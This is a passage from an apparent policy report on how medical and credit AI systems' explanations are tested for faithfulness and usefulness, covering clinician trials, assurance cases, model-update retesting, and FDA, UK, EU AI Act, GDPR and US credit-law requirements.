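The last step is a trial with users. Suppose that, without explanations, clinicians catch 60% of the model's wrong answers, and the hospital wants to test whether explanations reduce this to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall, the trial needs about 385 decisions with explanations and 385 without, all on wrong answers. If each clinician judges 20 wrong answers, that takes 39 clinicians, and more once the hospital allows for similarities between one clinician's decisions. Running 24 such trials would be unrealistic, but the hospital could pick the best configuration in each domain and run four trials.

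Makers may be tempted to skip this step. Kamalov's protocol called for two memory clinic physicians to rate 50 reports for usefulness, but they did not do so. One physician confirmed the language model's own usefulness ratings, but that doesn't show whether the reports would improve a doctor's decisions.

A single trial also can't show how clinicians behave once they are used to the system. Delegates at the MHRA workshop feared that doctors would stop checking TORTUS's notes, a danger they called the "reliance bias paradox". The hospital could plant known errors in a training version every few months and count how many the staff catch.

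The report should give the claim, the definition of a failure, the numbers of patients and cases, and a separate result with its margin of error for each domain. If the hospital borrowed evidence, the report should state the value of τ and where it came from. van der Ben and colleagues propose a minimum checklist for reporting how testers obtained their scores, and Kamalov's paper lists every departure from the original plan, including the missing ratings. The report should also include the configurations that failed, because a reader who sees only one pass can't tell whether it was the only test or one of 24 that passed by chance.

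## How test results support an assurance case and survive model updates

An assurance case connects test results to a claim about safety, such as the claim that a hospital can safely use a system. Test results alone don't establish that claim. The case divides it into smaller claims that tests can support, and records the assumptions and doubts that remain. When the system changes, the maker can trace which results need replacing.

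### A worked argument for eye screening

A teaching case, *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening System*, describes software that looks for diabetic damage in photographs of the retina. For each patient, the software produces a grade, a confidence score, a Grad-CAM heatmap and a short written summary. A trained grader reviews these alongside the photographs and makes the final decision. The software detects 95.2% of the patients who need a referral and correctly clears 89.7% of the others.

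The top claim in the teaching case is that the explanations let graders understand, verify and appropriately act on the software's recommendations. The suggested supporting arguments are that the explanations match what the network did, fit into the graders' routine, make uncertainty clear and suit each audience. Learners have to supply the evidence. "Appropriately" is hard to test, so a manufacturer writing a real assurance case would do better to claim something measurable.

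The clinics carry out about 200,000 screenings a year. Suppose 5% of the patients, or 10,000, need a referral, and the maker claims that no more than 200 of them will go without one. The argument could look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects at least 95% of patients who need a referral | Accuracy test on British photographs | Some clinics may use cameras that were not in the test |
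| The heatmaps show the areas the network used | Tests that cover the highlighted areas and randomise the network's weights | The result may not hold for rare forms of the disease |
| Graders find at least 60% of the patients the software misses | Trial with graders on cases the software got wrong | Graders may be more careful in a trial than after three years of routine use |

If the software misses 5% of the 10,000 patients, it misses 500 people. If graders find 60% of them, 200 are still missed, so the top claim only just holds.

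But the calculation assumes that graders never reject a correct referral. The software wrongly flags 10.3% of the 190,000 patients who don't need a referral, so about two-thirds of its referrals are false alarms, and graders will get used to rejecting them. If they also rejected 1% of the correct referrals, about 95 more patients would go without one and the top claim would fail. The maker therefore needs a fourth claim, about how rarely graders reject correct referrals, and a trial that measures it.

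Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of assurance cases but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern, since people who set out to show that a system is safe may overlook evidence that it isn't. Explanations make this bias worse, because a heatmap centred on a lesion looks like proof. As a precaution, someone outside the project can try to refute each claim, for instance by searching for photographs with a convincing heatmap and a wrong grade.

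### Evidence for an assessor or a safeguard for a clinician

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) proposes a reusable template for arguments about explanations. The Alan Turing Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* borrows from it and quotes its main questions: who needs to understand the system, what they need to understand, which kind of explanation suits them and when they need it. Ward's separate guidance, *Interpretability requirements*, distinguishes explanations that help developers find a model's weaknesses from those that help users understand individual decisions.

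An explanation can support an assurance case by giving an assessor evidence, before release, that the model works for the right reasons, or by helping a clinician catch errors during use. Jia, McDermid, Lawton and Habli consider both uses in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021). Using a model that helps doctors decide when to take patients off a ventilator, they set out a safety argument showing where and how explanation methods can contribute to a safety case. They conclude that these methods are valuable but can't establish safety alone.

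*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* gives a simulated example of how an assessor might use explanations. SHAP scores suggest that a sepsis warning system relies too heavily on age and white blood cell count and too little on lactate and breathing rate. The maker records this as a hazard, retrains the model and adds new SHAP scores to the safety case as evidence of a better balance. The framework treats such evidence as supporting but not conclusive. This caution is justified because a SHAP score can look sensible even when the model responds wrongly to a change in the patient. The maker should also raise the lactate values in a set of patient records and check that the predicted risk rises.

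Explanations count as evidence that a model has no hidden fault only if the maker shows that they would have revealed one. The maker can test this by planting a fault, for example by training a copy of the eye-screening network on photographs in which a small label marks the sick patients, and then checking whether the heatmaps highlight the label. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the real network relies on a shortcut like this. Finding no shortcut in its heatmaps reduces that chance to about 2% if heatmaps reveal 90% of planted shortcuts, but only to about 15% if they reveal 30%. This test doesn't require a trial with clinicians, because the assessor reads the explanations and has time to study the results.

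An explanation that serves as a safeguard needs a trial with the people who will use it, on cases where the system is wrong. The trial should report results for false alarms and missed cases separately. When the eye-screening software raises a false alarm, the heatmap may highlight a reflection or a speck of dust, which a grader can recognise. When the software misses a lesion, the heatmap may highlight nothing, which could even reassure the grader. Since the top claim is about missed patients, showing that heatmaps help graders recognise false alarms would not support it.

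An explanation can work as evidence in a safety case but fail to protect patients during use, or the reverse. For example, the heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' trial could have shown an assessor that the model was biased, but they hardly helped clinicians. A manufacturer with a similar result could keep the heatmaps as evidence in its safety case and stop claiming that they protect patients during use.

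### Which claims lose their evidence

Suppose the maker retrains the eye-screening network and the new version still detects 95.2% of the patients who need a referral. It still misses 480 of the 10,000, but they may be different patients. If graders had learned where the old version tended to fail, they might now find 50% of the missed patients, down from 60%. That would leave 240 people without a referral instead of 192, although the software's accuracy hasn't changed.

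The maker can still support its accuracy claim with the new test. Its evidence about the graders no longer applies, because they now face different errors and different heatmaps. Nor does its evidence about the heatmaps, since retraining alone can change them greatly, as Arun and colleagues found with two copies of the same network. The assessor's evidence that the network ignores labels is also out of date. Jia and colleagues say makers should regenerate explanations when they update a model. The new explanations then need the same tests as the old ones.

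Replacing Grad-CAM with another attribution method doesn't change the network, so its accuracy stays the same and everything the assessor learned about how it works still applies. But graders now see different pictures, so the maker has to repeat both the faithfulness tests and the trial.

The effect of a new prompt depends on what the language model does. If the model only turns the network's grade into a written summary, a new prompt invalidates the evidence about the summary but not the evidence about the heatmaps. If one language model produces both the diagnosis and the reason, a new prompt can change either, so a steady accuracy score supports only the accuracy claim. A new prompt greatly improved the explanations in Kamalov's dementia study, but a prompt change could just as easily make explanations worse by accident.

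The safeguard can also disappear without any change to the software. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers seven products that the regulator examined with their makers between April 2025 and March 2026. One of them, DeepX AI, sorts skin lesions by their risk of cancer, and its maker explored whether clinicians could gradually stop confirming its results. The model would stay the same, but its explanations can't help clinicians catch errors if no clinician reads them. The MHRA concludes that the significance of a change can't be determined by its technical type alone.

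Another product, PANProfiler Colorectal, analyses images of tumour tissue. Its maker compared version 1.0 with version 1.1, which used better-checked data and an optimised model. Performance improved, and the intended purpose, decision logic and risk class stayed the same. The maker regarded this as a meaningful improvement without added risk, but current guidance doesn't make clear whether such an update counts as significant.

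PANProfiler supports its results with measurements of the tissue and tumour in the image. These are easier to compare between model versions than heatmaps. But they describe the slide, and the model may have relied on something else, so unchanged measurements after an update wouldn't show that the model still worked in the same way.

### Agreeing changes in advance

Testing every update from scratch and waiting for a regulator to approve it would delay improvements, including safety fixes. A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid this. Before release, the maker and regulator agree which changes the maker may make and how it will check them. Changes within the plan then need no new approval. The idea comes from the FDA, which issued guidance on such plans in August 2025. *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* (Templeman-Coleman, 2026) lists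 three parts of a plan: the permitted changes, the method for making them safely, and an assessment of their effects. Every change has to keep the device within its intended use.

Templeman-Coleman's team at NHS England tried out a plan in the MHRA's sandbox, using Safe Summarisation as the test product. Safe Summarisation uses a language model to summarise patients' hospital stays when they go home. The plan covered changes to the prompt, the reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring settings. Each type of change had its own trigger, required evidence, traffic-light status and human sign-off.

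The team monitored qualities such as completeness, the rate of invented content and groundedness, which is how well the patient's records support the summary. It used the same measures to decide whether a change could go ahead. Under the plan, for example, a new language model had to meet the agreed thresholds before it could replace the old one. Poor monitoring results could also prompt a change.

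This is a sensible design, but none of the published measures covers faithfulness. A summary can match a patient's records perfectly without showing how the model wrote it. That may be acceptable for a product that only summarises. A maker that used the same plan for a diagnostic product would need separate thresholds for the explanations, because otherwise it could install a model with worse explanations and still pass every check.

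Under the plan, a new language model could count as a major or a minor change, depending partly on whether it belonged to the same family as the old one. That rule may work for the quality of summaries, but it is risky for explanations, because two models from the same family differed about as much as any other pair in Young's hint tests.

The trial also used only synthetic patient data, so it doesn't show whether the plan would catch a bad update in a real hospital. TORTUS, a product in the same sandbox that writes clinical notes, had a guardrail against prompts designed to push it beyond its intended purpose. The guardrail worked well in a simulated environment but had no significant effect in real use, because users weren't trying to manipulate the software. Checking updates only against synthetic cases could likewise give results that don't hold in real use.

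Draft British regulations published in 2026 would formally recognise these plans in law, but only for products that an independent approved body must assess. They would exclude devices in the lowest risk class, such as TORTUS, so a regulator would have no such plan to enforce for a product that depends heavily on a changing language model.

### When another company owns the model

Many hospital products use another company's language model. If that company alters the model, the product can change without any action by its maker. The MHRA's *Advancing AI Regulation in Healthcare* (2026) warns that such products' behaviour can shift significantly without explicit design changes. Makers in the sandbox also found it hard to link these shifts to specific events, but a change control plan depends on someone knowing when a change has happened.

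The maker's best protection is a contract that fixes the model version and requires notice before the supplier withdraws it. The notice period should be long enough to test the replacement while the old version still runs. A contract that guarantees only equal or better accuracy isn't enough, because the explanations can change even if accuracy doesn't fall.

The maker also needs to detect unannounced changes. It can run a fixed set of test cases every week and score the explanations the same way each time. Suppose 180 of 200 explanations normally pass. Chance alone would rarely reduce that to 167 or fewer, so the maker could set an alarm at 167. If the true pass rate fell from 90% to 80%, a weekly run would trigger the alarm about 91% of the time. If it fell only to 87%, a run would trigger the alarm about 9% of the time, so the maker should also look at the trend over several weeks.

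Testing on a fixed set of cases helps to show whether a change in scores comes from the model or from the patients. Octopath, a cancer detection product in the sandbox, had a sensitivity of about 91%, but this varied notably from week to week, which its maker attributed to shifts in the patient population. If scores fall for new patients but hold steady on the fixed cases, the patients or the equipment have probably changed. If both fall, the model is the more likely cause.

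Tests that intervene inside a model need access that suppliers of closed models rarely give. If a maker's safety case relies on such a test, the maker needs the supplier to repeat it for each version of the model. Otherwise the maker has to withdraw the claim the test supported and rely on tests of the model's outputs.

### When to retest

The MHRA report doesn't set levels of retesting for explanations. A reasonable rule is to repeat the tests behind every claim that has lost its evidence, as follows:

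| What happens | Retest | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A different model or a new supplier version replaces the old one | Full | Accuracy, explanation tests and clinician trial |
| The system moves to new tasks or a new group of patients | Full | Accuracy, explanation tests and clinician trial |
| The fixed cases trigger an alarm and nobody can explain why | Full | Accuracy, explanation tests and clinician trial |
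| The maker retrains the same design on similar data | Partial | Accuracy and explanation tests, by patient group |
| The maker rewords the prompt | Partial | Accuracy and tests of the written explanations |
| The maker changes the explanation method but not the model | Partial | Explanation tests and clinician trial |
| Clinicians spend less time checking or correct fewer outputs | Partial | Clinician trial |
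| The software moves to new servers and gives identical outputs on the fixed cases | Monitoring only | Nothing |

A maker that retrains its model every month can't run a clinician trial each time. After retraining or changing a prompt, it could keep the old trial result if the new version makes mostly the same errors and explains them similarly. It would first have to measure how much the old version's explanations vary between runs, to know how much difference to expect by chance. If the new version differs by more than that, the maker should repeat the trial. The assurance case should list as an assumption that clinicians will respond to both versions alike, since no study has shown how similar the versions must be for this to hold.

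Results by patient group matter because a change that helps one group can harm another. DeepX AI's maker considered retraining its model if monitoring showed that it performed worse on some skin tones. After such retraining, a better overall score could hide new errors on other skin tones.

The row on clinicians' behaviour covers a decline in checking that no software test would detect. TORTUS scored 0.989 for precision in real use, which helps to explain the fear that doctors would stop checking its notes. Workshop participants suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on each review and how much they edit. Both measures are indirect, since a doctor may edit less because the notes have improved, but a sharp fall in either is a good reason to test whether doctors catch planted errors.

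For rare diseases, monitoring may not produce an alarm in time. Eye2Gene, which helps identify genetic eye diseases, has few patients, and genetic tests often can't confirm whether its answer was right. A product like this should also be retested on a fixed date, even if nothing appears to have changed.

The plan also has to state what happens between an alarm and the end of the retest. If the maker controls the model, it can restore the previous version, for which the old evidence still holds. If the supplier has already withdrawn that version, the hospital should go back to working without the system until the new model has passed. Keeping the new model running with its explanations hidden isn't safe, because even if the original trial measured how many errors clinicians catch without explanations, it did so on the old model's errors.

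## What present law asks of explanations in medicine and credit

A company can sell medical AI in the United States, Britain or the European Union without measuring how faithful its explanations are. Some rules require an explanation but not proof that it is true. Credit law is stricter. An American lender that refuses a loan must give the real reasons, although it can choose how to identify them.

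| Rule | What needs explaining | To whom | Proof of faithfulness | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision-support software | The basis of a recommendation | Health professional | None | Law, for makers that want the exemption |
| FDA discussion paper, August 2026 | Nothing specific | – | None | Not binding |
| British device rules | How to use the device safely | User | None | Law |
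| EU AI Act, Article 13 | How to interpret the output | Hospital or bank | Not expressly required | Law, with postponed start |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | How to oversee the system | Person in charge of oversight | Not expressly required | Law, with postponed start |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Person affected | None | Law, covers credit but few medical uses |
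| EU data protection law, Article 15 | The logic of an automated decision | Person affected | Must be true, but no set test | Law in force |
| US credit law | The principal reasons for a refusal | Applicant | Must be accurate, but no set test | Law in force |

### How software can avoid FDA review

Software can count as a medical device, but in December 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act. As Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) sets out, the exemption has four conditions:

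1. The software is not for analysing medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests or sensors.
2. It is for displaying, analysing or printing medical information.
3. It is for supporting health professionals, or giving them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is for enabling the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation.

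All four concern what the software is intended to do. The maker doesn't have to measure how often professionals manage to review the basis for a recommendation, or show that the stated basis produced it. A product can therefore avoid regulatory review partly because doctors can check its reasons, and no regulator checks in advance whether those reasons are true.

The first condition keeps chest X-ray classifiers and their heatmaps under FDA regulation. A language model that works only from symptoms and clinical notes could qualify for the exemption, so written explanations are more likely than heatmaps to reach doctors without review, even though researchers still disagree about how to test them.

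The "basis" of a recommendation could mean the evidence for it or whatever led the software to make it. Suppose a language model recommends an antibiotic and cites the hospital's guideline, which played no part in its answer. The citation is enough under the first meaning, because the doctor can compare the recommendation with the guideline, but it misstates the basis under the second. The first meaning fits the purpose of the exemption better, since a doctor who checks the guideline isn't relying on the software.

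But that protects patients only if doctors check well, and the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study often gave up a correct answer when the cited sources seemed to support the model's wrong one.

### The January 2026 guidance

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies these conditions. The current version was issued on 29 January, just over three weeks after an earlier one. The guidance doesn't bind makers or courts, but a maker that follows it can expect the agency not to intervene.

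The largest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, the FDA treated such software as a device. It now intends not to enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it illustrates but doesn't define. One of its examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA will still regulate software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours, or that analyses an image to reach its recommendation.

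A doctor given only one recommendation has no alternatives to compare it with, and so depends more on the reason given for it. In the same revision, the FDA removed its discussion of automation bias, meaning over-reliance on a computer's output.

The FDA also changed its advice on the fourth condition and now recommends presenting the basis without information overload, with the information most relevant to the decision first and further detail available. National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. This is sensible because a doctor with two minutes to treat a patient can't study a long explanation.

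The advice on overload has a drawback, because a short explanation has to omit something and the FDA doesn't ask makers to show that the factors they put first are the ones that most affected the output. According to Frier Levitt, another law firm, the agency recommends disclosing the intended use, the patients covered, the inputs required, and a plain-language account of how the maker developed and validated the algorithm. A doctor could learn from these disclosures that a sepsis model had worked well in 5,000 adults, but not why it had flagged a particular patient.

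The FDA applies the conditions the same way whether or not the software uses machine learning. This is reasonable for a simple risk score, where the formula is the explanation, but less suitable for a neural network, whose explanation can be wrong even if the recommendation is right.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use models such as chatbots. The paper is not draft or final guidance, and the FDA says it does not intend to set out what evidence it will expect from makers.

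The FDA suggests rating each function on how far it acts by itself and on how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels for the first scale: giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone. The second scale runs from limited to severe.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares applications to the FDA, gives some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't lower the rating of advice that directs someone towards an action.

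Explanations have some bearing on both scales, though neither includes them. *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that the FDA considers software for patients potentially riskier than software for professionals, because patients may not know enough to recognise a wrong output. A maker might argue that a good explanation solves this problem. The agency would then need evidence that patients catch more errors with the explanation than without it, since a persuasive explanation could lead them to catch fewer.

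The FDA proposes testing devices in a way loosely modelled on how hospitals and licensing boards assess doctors. Makers would first run a device through a large set of test cases, then confirm its performance in real or realistic clinical conditions. They would test "the final user-facing device" rather than the underlying model alone (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). This fits the evidence on carry-over, since a different prompt or display can change what an explanation discloses.

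The test cases would cover ten areas, including emergencies, limits on the device's scope, clinical knowledge, communication and performance in different groups of patients. According to Innolitics, none of the ten is explainability. The closest are these:

- **Communication:** whether the device suits the user's health literacy and avoids encouraging automation bias
- **Calibration:** whether it expresses false confidence on contested or outdated points
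- **Robustness:** whether its answers hold up when testers repeat or reword a question

A device could do well in all three areas even if its explanations were unfaithful. The test for automation bias could still detect the worst consequence if it measured how often users accept wrong answers. That would test usefulness, and it could protect patients without anyone measuring faithfulness.

The FDA lists five options for clinical testing: running the device on old cases, running it alongside normal care with its outputs hidden, trying it on actors who play patients, having clinicians judge its results on real cases, and running a prospective study. If staff never see the outputs, a trial can't show whether the explanations mislead them. The agency would not require a prospective study for every device, so a maker might satisfy the proposed scheme without finding out how the device's explanations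 affect clinicians' decisions.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers could repeat the original test cases, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. The clinicians can spot implausible reasons, but they can't tell whether a plausible one is faithful just by reading it. Repeating the test cases would show that an update had made explanations worse only if those cases tested explanations in the first place.

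There are few precedents for this. MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics, however, points to UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc uses a language model to talk to patients, but a fixed protocol inside the software governs what it does. The maker can therefore take the explanation directly from the protocol, which avoids much of the difficulty of finding out why a language model gave an answer.

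### A reusable file on the underlying model

The FDA suggests that the developer of a general-purpose model, known as a foundation model, could voluntarily submit a confidential file about it. Several device makers that build on the model could then cite the file with the developer's permission. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists possible contents, including the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures, its results on health benchmarks, its results for different groups of patients, and commitments to give notice of updates.

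Such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Each maker would still have to show that its device was safe and effective for its settings, users and purpose.

That restriction matters particularly for explanations. A description of the training data is true of every product that uses the same version of the model, but a faithfulness score may apply only to the prompt and questions used to produce it, as in Kamalov's dementia study. A score in the file could help a maker choose a model to test but could not replace the maker's own test.

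The file could be more useful for tests that need access to a closed model's internal values, because the developer could run the tests and send the results to the FDA without revealing them to competitors. The tests would have to use medical questions, with prompts like those in the final products. The FDA acknowledges that developers have little incentive to disclose such information and asks what would make a voluntary file worthwhile.

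### Responses to the discussion paper

According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the FDA received more than 500 conflicting comments on how it should regulate these devices. Three of them have some bearing on explanations.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports using the two scales to guide how much evidence a device needs, but opposes using them to decide its legal class. The Chamber objects to general "competency" and wants makers to test each clinical task a device has to perform, showing where it works reliably, where it doesn't and what remains uncertain. This would produce separate evidence for each task, which is half of what advocates of testing explanations want. The Chamber has a commercial reason to favour this approach, since a maker with one narrow product would have less to test. Its letter is about how well devices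 perform and doesn't address whether their explanations are faithful.

Provider groups say technology companies should be accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because the companies are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). But a company that gives doctors a reason for every output can argue that they had the means to catch a mistake. That argument is much weaker if the company never tested whether the reasons help doctors catch mistakes.

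The American Medical Association (AMA) asked for oversight in proportion to risk, but its own policy on explanations is more demanding. According to The Hearing Review's *AMA Adopts New Policy for Transparency in AI Tools for Medical Care*, the association wants clinical AI to explain its outputs in terms that doctors can interpret, and wants an independent body, not the developer, to judge whether it does. The AMA's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* adds that explainability can't replace randomised trials and other evidence of safety. The policy doesn't bind manufacturers, but it addresses who should check the explanations, which the law on medical AI mostly leaves open.

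The FDA may take a long time to turn this into policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later. The firm also notes that the FDA hasn't said how much evidence it would want for each combination of the two scales. Lenz makes the more basic criticism that the FDA's paper doesn't discuss how makers should write the design requirements from which pass marks follow. A maker that never wrote down what its explanations are for would have no pass mark for them.

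### How rarely FDA summaries document explanations

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for devices that it does review. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 and looked for evidence on six qualities, including robustness, fairness and explainability. It excluded the 586 with no relevant evidence and analysed the other 519.

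Only 18 of the 519 summaries (3.5%) documented anything about explainability, and five used the word. Those 18 make up 1.6% of all 1,105 summaries. The yearly figure never exceeded 5.5% and was zero in 2023. Evidence of robustness appeared in 299 of the 519 (57.6%).

Even the figure of 18 overstates how many makers reported testing their explanations. Salih and colleagues counted a summary if it described an interpretable output, such as a heatmap or a highlighted region. A maker could qualify by saying that its device displays heatmaps, without reporting whether they were faithful, consistent or useful.

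The count may also be too low. The researchers' software searched for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable", but "heatmap" and "saliency" weren't on the published keyword list. The team also read reports with no keyword matches, which should have caught some of the missing cases. More importantly, a summary is much shorter than the application behind it, and the FDA may have seen tests of explanations that the summaries leave out. The study therefore shows only what a hospital can learn from the summaries.

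The share of summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while the share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. The fall matters here because a maker would probably report a trial of clinicians using its explanations under usability.

### Britain

British device law, mainly the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, requires makers to show that a device is safe and performs as intended, and to give users the information they need to use it safely. It does not specifically require makers to explain individual AI outputs, so they have no duty to test explanations as such. But a maker that relies on explanations to control a risk should expect to justify that reliance.

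DCB0129, the National Health Service's standard for makers of health software, imposes a similar duty. A maker has to list the hazards, say how it controls each one and check that the controls work. A maker that lists "clinician accepts a wrong diagnosis" as a hazard and heatmaps as the control would need some evidence that heatmaps reduce the danger. Jabbour and colleagues' trial suggests that they may hardly reduce it. The standard doesn't specify a test, and a maker can avoid having to provide this evidence by listing a different control.

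Participants at the MHRA's March 2025 workshop discussed what more the regulator might want. One product they considered was OncoFlow, which helps clinicians plan cancer treatment. They favoured a separate explanatory statement for each audience. An oncologist might need to know which test results led to a plan, while a patient might need a plain account of what the software did and who made the decision.

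This is a sensible idea, but it makes testing harder. A statement that is faithful in the oncologist's version can become misleading when someone shortens it for the patient, for instance by dropping a factor that weighed against the treatment. Each version would need its own faithfulness test and its own readers in a trial. The participants' views are not binding, and the MHRA has not required separate statements.

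The National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which advises the MHRA, published its recommendations in September 2026. These are also advisory, so makers will have to follow them only if ministers put them into law. Until then, the MHRA can reflect them in its guidance.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an independent body has to assess it before sale, as is the case for most diagnostic software. Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness are also high-risk, except those used only to detect fraud.

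Article 13 requires a maker to design a high-risk system so that the organisation using it, such as a hospital, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and, where applicable, its capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. "Where applicable" matters because it suggests that a system might have no such capacity. The article doesn't mention faithfulness.

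Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system, such as the radiologist or loan officer, rather than the patient or borrower. The maker must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, to interpret the system's output correctly, taking account of the available interpretation tools, and to override that output.

A duty to test explanations can be inferred from these articles and Article 9. The latter requires makers to test whether a high-risk system meets the Act's other requirements, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance. A maker that relies on heatmaps to make its output interpretable should therefore test whether they do so. An unfaithful heatmap leads a radiologist to misinterpret the output, which Article 14 is meant to prevent. This seems the better reading, but a maker could reply that a radiologist needs only a description of the output and its error rate to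 interpret it. The Act doesn't settle the point, so the answer will depend largely on the technical standards that makers use to show compliance.

None of this applies to new medical devices yet. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk requirements, including Articles 9, 13 and 14, as follows:

| System | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring and other listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
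| Medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Products already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design. A hospital could therefore still be using untested heatmaps well after August 2028. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk requirements don't apply directly. If that became law, makers would have duties like those in Articles 13 and 14 only as far as the Commission added them to the rules on medical devices.

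Article 86 is the only one of the three that gives the affected person a right. The person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation if an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The explanation has to cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

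The right under Article 86 applies to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, emergency triage and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare. It does not apply to a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A patient whose cancer a device missed would therefore have no claim under Article 86, but someone whom an emergency department's triage system sent to the back of the queue might.

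Even where the right applies, the organisation doesn't have to prove that its explanation is faithful, and it may know little about how the system works. A bank that bought its scoring model would have to rely on what the seller told it. The 2026 amendments didn't postpone Article 86, but they did postpone the classification of systems as high-risk, on which it depends, so it is doubtful that anyone can make much use of the article before December 2027.

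### The reasons actually applied: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a similar right. Someone subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

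A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found it inadequate. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

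The word "actually" requires the explanation to be faithful, so a company that sends a clear but false account of its logic has not complied. The Court did not prescribe a test, but it suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is easy to check. If a company tells an applicant that she would have passed with two more years at the same address, anyone with access to the system can change that entry, rerun the system and see whether she passes.

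A list of SHAP scores would not give the same assurance. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a user can't rely on such a score alone to predict how changing an input would affect the output.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that national law can't automatically exclude access for that reason. If there is a dispute, the company has to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the person's interest in access against the company's interest in secrecy. This lets an outsider check an explanation, but only for one person and usually after the refusal.

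The judgment guides courts throughout the EU, though it no longer binds British ones. It has less effect in medicine, where a doctor normally makes the final decision, so it isn't fully automated. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might cover a hospital whose staff almost always follow a triage score. Hospitals that gradually stop checking an AI's outputs could therefore have to explain them by law.

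### Refusing a loan in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. This applies even when a person took part in the decision. "You did not reach the qualifying score" isn't specific enough. According to the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

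The lender can't leave out a principal reason just because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender has to say so in the notice, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying a loan. A lender that adjusted its reasons to match what applicants expect would risk breaking the law. A medical AI company faces no such rule, so it can adjust its explanations to fit medical knowledge, as He and colleagues did.

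The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. It normally doesn't need to list more than four reasons.

The commentary also describes acceptable ways to pick the reasons for a model that adds up points. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Suppose the pass mark is 75:

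| | Income | Credit history | Existing debts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 10 | 20 | 15 | 45 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 25 | 28 | 22 | 75 |
| Average of all applicants | 22 | 38 | 24 | 84 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in income (15 points) when compared with applicants who narrowly passed, but in credit history (18 points) when compared with all applicants. Both answers are accurate, but they would give the applicant different ideas about what to improve first. A notice can list all the factors when there are three, but when there are 300, the choice of comparison group can determine which reasons appear.

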